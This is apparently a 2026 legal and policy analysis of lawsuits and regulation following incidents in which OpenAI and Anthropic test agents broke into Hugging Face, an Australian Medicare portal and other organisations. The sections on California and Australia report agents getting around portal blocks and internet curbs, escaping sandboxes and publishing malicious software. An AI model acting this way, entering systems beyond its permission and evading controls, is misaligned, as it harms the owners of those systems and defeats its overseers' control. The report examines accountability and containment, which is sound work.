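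California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri disagreed, saying the company had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to, and had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

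### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It protects consumers and the public as well as competitors. The state can win by showing that a practice meets any one of the three descriptions. Blycha and colleagues list four practices that the state challenges: creating a public nuisance, making misleading statements about safety, causing or allowing agents to enter other people's systems, and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

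The Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and in effect lets the state enforce that other law with its own remedies. California has used it this way with its nuisance claim. This adds penalties that nuisance law does not provide, but this part of the case will fail if the nuisance claim does.

The unfairness claim is less certain, because California's courts have never settled on one test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require the practice to go against a policy already set out in a constitution, statute or regulation, and a few use a federal test that asks whether consumers suffered a substantial injury they could not reasonably have avoided. California would prefer the weighing test, because it would only have to show that testing without proper containment does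 more harm than good. If the judge required an existing policy, the state might struggle to find a law that covers how OpenAI should have built its sandbox.

When the state sues under the fraudulent branch, it has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. This test closely resembles the one in Florida's suit. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies.

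OpenAI might argue that its posts about safety contribute to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Kasky v. Nike (2002), after Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated those statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. OpenAI's descriptions of its own test environments seem similar. A general promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague to be false, but the state could check a claim that someone monitors every test against the company's records. This part of the case looks the strongest because the state could win it without proving that anyone outside OpenAI suffered harm.

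### Public nuisance, from lead paint to AI agents

Public nuisance began as a way for officials to deal with blocked roads and foul-smelling workshops. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that injures health, offends the senses or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant caused it or helped cause it. An official who proves all this can ask for abatement, an order requiring the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

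The best precedent for California is People v. ConAgra Grocery Products (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint in old houses. The companies had stopped selling the paint decades earlier and did not control the houses. A state appeals court still held them liable because they, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. The appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, which reduced the fund to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

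The appeals court rejected the companies' argument that lead in private homes was a series of private problems rather than a public one. It said that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the community has a right to housing that does not poison children. Bonta can make the same argument about the internet. California trial judges must follow published decisions of the state's appeals courts, so the judge in the OpenAI case will have to start from this reasoning.

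In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court instead reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million for contributing to the opioid crisis through its marketing of painkillers. The court held that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that such products rarely interfere with a right held by the public as a whole, that a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it, and that manufacturers could otherwise face unlimited liability. It also thought legislators should set opioid policy.

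The ruling does not bind California's courts, and its point about control does not apply to OpenAI. Johnson & Johnson's pills passed through distributors, doctors and pharmacists before anyone misused them, whereas the agents were running in OpenAI's own test when they attacked. In this respect California's case is closer to the traditional case of a factory that lets its waste run into a river, and it is stronger than the lead-paint case, where the companies had made their last sales decades earlier.

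The case is weaker on harm. Lead had measurably damaged the health of children in many homes. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cyber tests, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. A judge may well see this as an injury to one company. California's broader argument is about what might happen next. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. Courts can act against a nuisance before it does damage, but they want evidence that the danger is real. The state therefore needs evidence from the other incidents, and it needs OpenAI to reveal what happened in the ones that are still secret.

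The court will also have to decide whether the interference was unreasonable. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will presumably emphasise the value of testing, since a developer that never checks whether its model can attack computers will release it without knowing whether it can. Both can be right, because reasonableness depends on how much safer OpenAI could have made the test and what it would have sacrificed to do so. The risk is hard to justify if better isolation would have made the test only a little slower, but easier to justify if isolation would have made the results meaningless.

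### The penalty and the court order

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which California is seeking from each defendant. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so the total depends largely on the judge's decision. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum for two defendants is $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered is a violation, the maximum is $88 million. The higher count seems unlikely, since many of those actions were probably trivial steps in a single intrusion.

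The judge could also count misleading statements instead of intrusions, as happened when California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each one, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million of the total. There is no right to a jury in these cases, so OpenAI does not face the risk of jurors counting the violations, as they did in Meta's New Mexico case. The doubling for two defendants is uncertain as well. A California appeals court held in Emery v. Visa (2002) that a company is liable under this law only for practices in which it took part itself, so the state must show that the Foundation took part, not merely that it controls the company.

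Even $88 million would be modest for OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but experimental agents have no customers, so it would be difficult to calculate what the company earned by testing them carelessly. Barmann says the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them. Any penalties would go to the government, and Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim.

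The injunction could matter much more. It would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Developers now largely decide for themselves how secure their sandboxes should be. An injunction would make this a legal duty for OpenAI, which would risk being held in contempt of court if it disobeyed, with further penalties for each day the breach continued. The injunction would not bind other developers, though their lawyers would certainly read it.

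OpenAI can argue that no order is necessary because it has already changed its practices. Courts do not usually grant an injunction against conduct that is unlikely to happen again. The company has promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention. After the September episode, it also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", Press Trust of India, September 2026). But that episode weakens OpenAI's argument because it came after the first round of improvements.

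An injunction would be difficult to write because it has to be specific enough for OpenAI to know whether it is complying, and a judge is not well placed to say what makes a sandbox secure when the models inside it improve every few months. A sensible order would require certain results, such as automatic shutdown when an agent leaves its sandbox, and appoint an independent expert to check them. A settlement could include similar terms without a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

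The lawsuit may be useful before any of this happens. If it survives OpenAI's first attempt to have it dismissed, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal to answer. OpenAI would then be answering to what Bovens calls a forum. One objection is that the suit penalises openness, since California is using OpenAI's own warnings and figures against it. That concern is reasonable for voluntary disclosures, but less persuasive for the figure of more than 80 incidents, which OpenAI gave to investigators and not to the public.

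### Other developers and their test contractor

OpenAI's main public answer is that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Like its similar reply to the eight states, this is not a defence, and here it may help California. If every major lab had identified the problem, so had OpenAI, which makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable. Common industry practice is relevant to whether a company took reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors did not carry them either.

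OpenAI was not the only company whose models broke into other organisations' systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved Irregular, an outside contractor that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

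Involving a contractor makes responsibility harder to assign. In a test of this kind, the developer knows the model, including whether it has tried to escape before, and decides which safeguards to remove. The contractor sets up the test environment and knows whether that environment is connected to the internet and whether the targets are imaginary. An accident can happen because the developer did not pass on a warning, because the contractor left a connection open, or because each assumed the other had checked.

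Under American law, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but the exceptions cover much of this situation. The developer is liable for its own carelessness, for example if it chose an unqualified contractor or withheld what it knew about the model. It can also be liable for the contractor's mistakes if the work is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions. Courts developed that exception for work such as demolition and blasting, and it could reasonably apply to attacking simulated computer networks with a model that lacks its usual safeguards. The two companies can settle by contract which of them finally pays, but they cannot take away the rights of the organisation whose systems the model entered.

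Under Emery v. Visa, an attorney general suing under California's Unfair Competition Law could not attribute Irregular's mistakes to Anthropic, Meta or Google. The state would have to show something the developer did itself, such as lowering the safeguards or telling the public that it supervised its tests. OpenAI has no contractor to blame in the Hugging Face case, which may be one reason it is an easier first defendant.

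It seems right to hold the developer accountable to the victim first, because the developer decides whether the test happens and can withhold the model until it has inspected the environment. The contractor should still have its own duties, because a firm that tests models for several competing developers could repeat the same mistake at each of them and may be the only party able to notice that it is recurring.

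Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California filed its case, and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, in which the Russian trade site Sostav summarizes an American report. European regulators are also inquiring into the incidents.

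The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has the widest investigation. An official confirmed on 30 September that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, "FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI", September 2026). The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices that resembles California's law, and in FTC v. Wyndham (2015) an appeals court accepted that poor data security can count as unfair. To apply that reasoning here, the FTC would have to show that weak containment causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Such orders against several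 developers would come closer than California's lawsuit to the industry-wide standards OpenAI says it wants.

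## Australia's response to the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal

Australia intends to legislate common standards for AI developers, reversing its earlier policy. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan dropped a proposal for mandatory "guardrails" and relied on existing law. Six months later an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, and ministers could not say whether the company had violated any law.

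### The case for relying on existing law

A 2024 government paper proposed the guardrails, which would require organisations developing or using high-risk AI to test it, manage its risks and keep records. That November, a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated AI law for the whole economy that would explicitly list general-purpose models among high-risk uses.

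The Australian Government's plan instead left AI to the laws and regulators that already covered each industry. According to the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, officials would handle major AI incidents through existing processes such as the general crisis management framework.

The main argument for this approach was economic. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it warned that badly designed rules could slow adoption and said AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. Existing law also treats like cases alike, since a bank that discriminates against a loan applicant breaks the same law whether a person or a program made the decision. In its April reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government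 (2026) compared AI to electricity. That comparison also supports the critics, because governments regulate the companies that generate electricity as well as the businesses that use it.

The critics' strongest evidence was the AI Legislation Stress Test, in which 64 experts in AI and public policy assessed five threats. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that the vast majority found current law inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, the lead author, accepted that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but said no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. He compared making Australian businesses answer for faults inside a developer's model to making drivers install their own airbags. People who work on AI policy may be more likely than others to think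 it is needed, but the Medicare incident illustrates Sadler's point because no Australian business had deployed the agent, so no industry regulator had a local company to question.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already changed policy before his government learned of the intrusion. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that in July 2026 he confirmed the government would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. The incident therefore influenced what the standards would contain but was not the original reason for them.

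### What the agent reached and when OpenAI told the government

In an internal OpenAI test on 18 June 2026, an agent had to find information online about public spending on medicines. It went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, though how it did so is not public, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

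OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. The portal did not hold individuals' private or financial data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the agent also retrieved source code and credentials. If so, the credentials are more worrying than the statistics, because they might have given access to other systems. But Albanese said in September that the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's models also visited three other health and crime statistics sites, though Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared normal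 and involved only public information.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia rarely checked the mailbox and did not alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, until 15 September, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

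The email came 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 of those days, so a legal deadline for reporting could have shortened only the last 30. Shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring by OpenAI, or for the government to notice the break-in itself.

In October, a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI about the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but only of personal information they hold themselves. The data in this incident belonged to someone else and apparently included no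 personal information.

### Why computer-crime offences fit badly

The most relevant offence is section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Restricted data means data behind an access control system, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecutor has to prove that a person:

- caused unauthorised access to the data, or an unauthorised change to it;
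- intended to cause that access or change; and
- knew that it was unauthorised.

The first element might not be difficult to prove. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which could describe the employee who started the test. The other two are harder to prove because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the closed part of the portal or knew at the time that it had. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer interviewed by Information Age, points out that the agent cannot meet the intent requirement either, since it has no legal personality. He thinks it would be very difficult to attribute intention or knowledge to the company when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

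Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, objects to calling the behaviour "misaligned", because developers program models to overcome obstacles. Her point is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the risk, but it does not prove the offence. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An employee who realises that a persistent agent *might* break into a website is at most reckless, and recklessness is not enough under section 478.1.

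A prosecutor could also try the Code's unusually broad rules on corporate crime. A court can attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, and can infer that permission from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. An employee, officer or agent must still have committed the act, and "agent" here means someone with authority to act for the company, not software. The prosecutor would therefore have to treat starting the test as the criminal act and rely on OpenAI's culture to prove intention. This seems the most promising argument under current law, but the prosecutor would need evidence that OpenAI had tolerated similar intrusions before June.

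The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 leads to much the same result. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the relevant part of the computer was open or closed to the user. The blocked files in the Medicare portal were clearly closed, but a prosecutor would still have to identify a person who intended to access them. Some of the Act's offences require only recklessness about the resulting damage, or no fault at all, but they also require intentional unauthorised access. The same is true when a victim sues under the Act.

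Accounts differ on whether OpenAI broke Australian law. In September, Marles said the incident raised questions about whether it had, and Albanese promised "legal consequences". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wanted Australia to prosecute. By November, Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked if OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. An Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, calls this unclear, which is more accurate because no court has considered the question.

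The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Their statement is not a finding that OpenAI acted lawfully. The lack of a report is also a strange reason for the government to rely on, since it owned the portal and Services Australia could have filed one.

### The rapid review's recommendations

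On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the recommendations with what the investigators found.

Recommendations for the government's own agencies include clearer rules on when to report and escalate a vulnerability, better incident response procedures, AI training, and disconnecting systems that do not need to be online. The Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews. These measures may do more to prevent another intrusion than any new offence would, because they also make the systems harder for human hackers to enter and work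 regardless of who built the agent.

The most important recommendation for AI companies is to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that involve agents. This would be much broader than an ordinary data breach law, because a developer might have to report an agent that evaded its controls even if it took nothing. Reportable incidents will need to be defined carefully. The government would receive too many trivial reports if the rule covered every brief loss of control, but limiting it to proven harm would leave out warning signs.

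The government has not said what the reporting deadline for companies will be. Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia must already report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and others within 72 hours. A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion by about 14 August.

The review also recommends exploring protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. This would be based on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use information that the victim of a cyberattack gives to certain agencies. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary inquiry's final report recommended similar rules for AI developers. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to report, but they could still investigate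 independently and penalise it on other evidence.

This would partly answer the complaint that California's lawsuit punishes OpenAI for being open. But the evidence of what an agent did is often only in the developer's logs, so if the protection covered the logs as well as the report, a company could become almost impossible to penalise by reporting promptly. It would be better to protect only the report and let the regulator demand the logs separately.

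### A "failure to prevent" offence

The review suggested two ways to reform the criminal law. One is to attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance" with the new standards. The other is to create a separate offence that would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The second option would remove the intent problem, because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions instead of its state of mind.

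The best-known model for such an offence is section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010. Prosecutors had struggled to convict large companies of bribery because they usually had to show that someone very senior was involved. Under section 7, a company is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or a sales agent, pays a bribe to win business for it, even if the directors did not know. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Later British offences on tax evasion and fraud use the phrase "reasonable procedures". Australia added its own version to the Criminal Code in 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, so its lawyers and courts would already have a similar domestic law to work from.

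The Section 7 model would need changes to apply to AI. It applies only when a person has committed bribery, including the mental part of that crime. An AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime, so the new offence would have to define harmful conduct by its effects. One possible definition is entering a computer system against its owner's restrictions. That would cover the Medicare intrusion, but a requirement of serious damage might not, given that Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

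The burden of proof may also differ. Under the Bribery Act, the company has to prove that its procedures were adequate. In the Australian proposal, as quoted by Information Age, failure to take reasonable steps is part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. That would be fairer to defendants, but harder for a prosecutor who knows much less than the developer about how it runs its tests. Australia's Parliament could move the burden to the company, as it did for foreign bribery.

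Reasonable steps would depend on the task. Walsh said a developer could prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but that would not have worked here because the test required finding information online. OpenAI could perhaps have limited the agent to certain websites, or stopped it automatically when it tried to get around a refusal. A court would want to know whether these controls were available in June and how much they would have interfered with the test.

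The proposal applies to the company responsible for developing the model, which suits the Medicare case because OpenAI both built the agent and ran it. It is less suitable when several companies share responsibility for a system. For example, if a software vendor gave a bank's loan assistant unnecessary access to outside systems, the vendor might have been better placed than the developer to prevent a break-in. Edison notes that the government has not decided how to divide liability or what level of corporate knowledge or negligence to require.

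A criminal offence could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, under section 7 even though the firm had itself reported the bribes to the police. An AI developer's lawyers would know about that risk, so before it creates the offence, Australia needs to decide how far its reporting protection applies in criminal cases.

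Some security specialists doubt that legal liability would change much. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the threat of prosecution had not prevented much in cybersecurity. But many hackers are anonymous or live where the police cannot reach them, whereas OpenAI has a known address, staff and a great deal of money. Kay also thought accountability might make developers more rigorous and delay rushed releases.

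### The proposed regulator and the AI Standards

The government also announced on 10 November that it would propose a dedicated AI safety regulator to enforce new duties under legislation called the Australian AI Standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

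The reference to development is important because the agent in the Medicare portal was not a product that anyone in Australia could buy, so a law on released models alone would not have covered it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in regulation. Australia's duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. They would cover OpenAI's internal tests abroad, at least on paper, but not those of a developer with no Australian business.

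It is not yet clear who would evaluate the models. Information Age reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would do it, while Reuters describes evaluation as part of the new regulator's work. The parliamentary inquiry suggested that evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and that Australia rely on the international network of AI safety institutes when a company trains its models abroad. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to do this work. The question is fair because Australia hosts little frontier AI development.

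Much else remains undefined, as Piper Alderman points out:

| Issue | Announced | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with "the most sophisticated models" | Whether the test is training compute, capability, revenue or something else |
| Evaluation | Companies must allow it | How much access evaluators get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
| Incident reports | "Rapid" notice to the government | Which incidents count, and the deadline |
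| Penalties | "Significant" | The amounts, and whether directors are personally liable |
| Protection for reporting | The government will explore it | Whether it becomes law, and what it covers |

The government had hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. By November it had pushed the bill's introduction back to 2027 and planned to publish more details before the end of the year. The parliamentary inquiry had released its final report by 2 December, when Piper Alderman noted that none of the 46 recommendations changed current law. Any new offence is unlikely to apply to the June intrusion, because Australian parliaments rarely make criminal law retrospective.

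## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Much of what Australia plans to require of AI developers is already law in the European Union. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties apply to the "provider", a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The Act provides no compensation, so a person harmed by a model still has to claim under product liability law or in negligence.

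### What every model developer must document

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the regulator on request;
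- tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The duty to inform other companies partly remedies the accountability horizon. In the loan example, the vendor no longer has to rely on its contract with the developer to get this information. But Article 53 does not require the vendor to tell the developer how the bank lends, so the developer may still not know what its model is doing.

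A vendor that gets no answer can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. Article 89(2) gives this right to "downstream providers", the companies that build a model into their own systems. A law firm's article on Mondaq points out that such a complaint does not settle the matter by itself but can give the AI Office the facts it needs to start an inquiry. Rejected loan applicants have different rights under Articles 85 and 86, which cover AI systems rather than the models inside them.

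The duties do not yet apply equally to all models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that anyone judging an enforcement step therefore has to know when the model came out as well as who made it.

### Models with systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

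Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would just exceed the threshold. The count includes operations used to fine-tune the model before release and to generate synthetic training data, but not those the model uses when answering.

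A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. The provider can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. This lets it cover a small but dangerous model, provided someone has identified the danger.

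Article 55 sets four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber threats.

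The duty to report covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that cause death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company and reads a few files may cause none of these, so it is unclear whether the break-in would have to be reported.

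### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

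Suppose a signatory is worried that a new model could carry out cyberattacks. Under the Code, the company must first write a safety framework that divides the risk into levels based on what the model can do and states the safeguards needed at each level. It then tests the model, with tools and instructions good enough to bring out its real abilities, and compares the results with those levels, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. By the time it releases the model, it must normally give the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

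The Code also calls for lighter tests earlier, at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. Its security rules class models that might copy themselves out of the developer's systems or sabotage the developer as insider threats, as they do disloyal employees, and list sandboxes among the protections.

The Code also requires a company to have independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. The company can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through it, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations have the skills and computers to test the largest models, so the second exception could become a common excuse. After release, the company must give outside researchers enough access, free of charge, to keep studying the model.

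ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described external testing as an obligation under the Act itself. That goes a little further than the text, because Article 55 requires evaluation without saying who must do it, and the Act's preamble allows "internal or independent external testing". A signatory that uses no outside evaluator will have trouble defending itself, but a company like Meta could argue that good internal tests are enough.

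The Code also makes incident reporting more precise. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents and gives the company five days to send a first report of a breach after learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Modified and open-weight models

Companies often adapt a model before using it, and doing so can make them responsible as providers under the Act. Separate tests determine when this happens for AI systems, such as the loan assistant, and for the models inside them.

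Article 25 covers high-risk AI systems. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the vendor that built the loan assistant would normally be its provider. The bank takes over that role if it puts its own name on the assistant or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it buys an ordinary office assistant and uses it to assess borrowers, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

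The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still share information and give reasonable technical help, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can easily add that statement to its terms, so a bank that changes a system's purpose may take on a provider's duties with little of the information it needs to perform them. The problem is not yet urgent, because the high-risk rules do not apply to lending until 2 December 2027.

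Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning for a lending product uses a tiny fraction of that. A company that does not know the original figure can use a third of the relevant threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has documentation duties only for what it changed.

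This rule spares thousands of small companies from writing reports about models they did not train. But the amount of computing a change takes is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A little fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing to help with an attack, and the company that did it would not become the provider. The original developer still has to consider such changes when it assesses the risks of release, although it may be unable to prevent them.

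Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Article 53 exempts developers of these models from the documentation duties if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk. This division seems sensible, because publishing a model helps outsiders inspect it but also makes mistakes permanent. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but could not recall copies already downloaded.

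### The Commission's powers

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over model developers, which grow more severe down the table.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To check whether a provider is complying | Documents and other information by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access to the model, including its source code, for AI Office staff or independent experts |
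| Corrective measures (Article 93) | To secure compliance, or after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | Safeguards, limits on availability, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission does not have to go through these in order. It can fine a company for refusing an information request or giving a misleading answer, even if the model turns out to be safe. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

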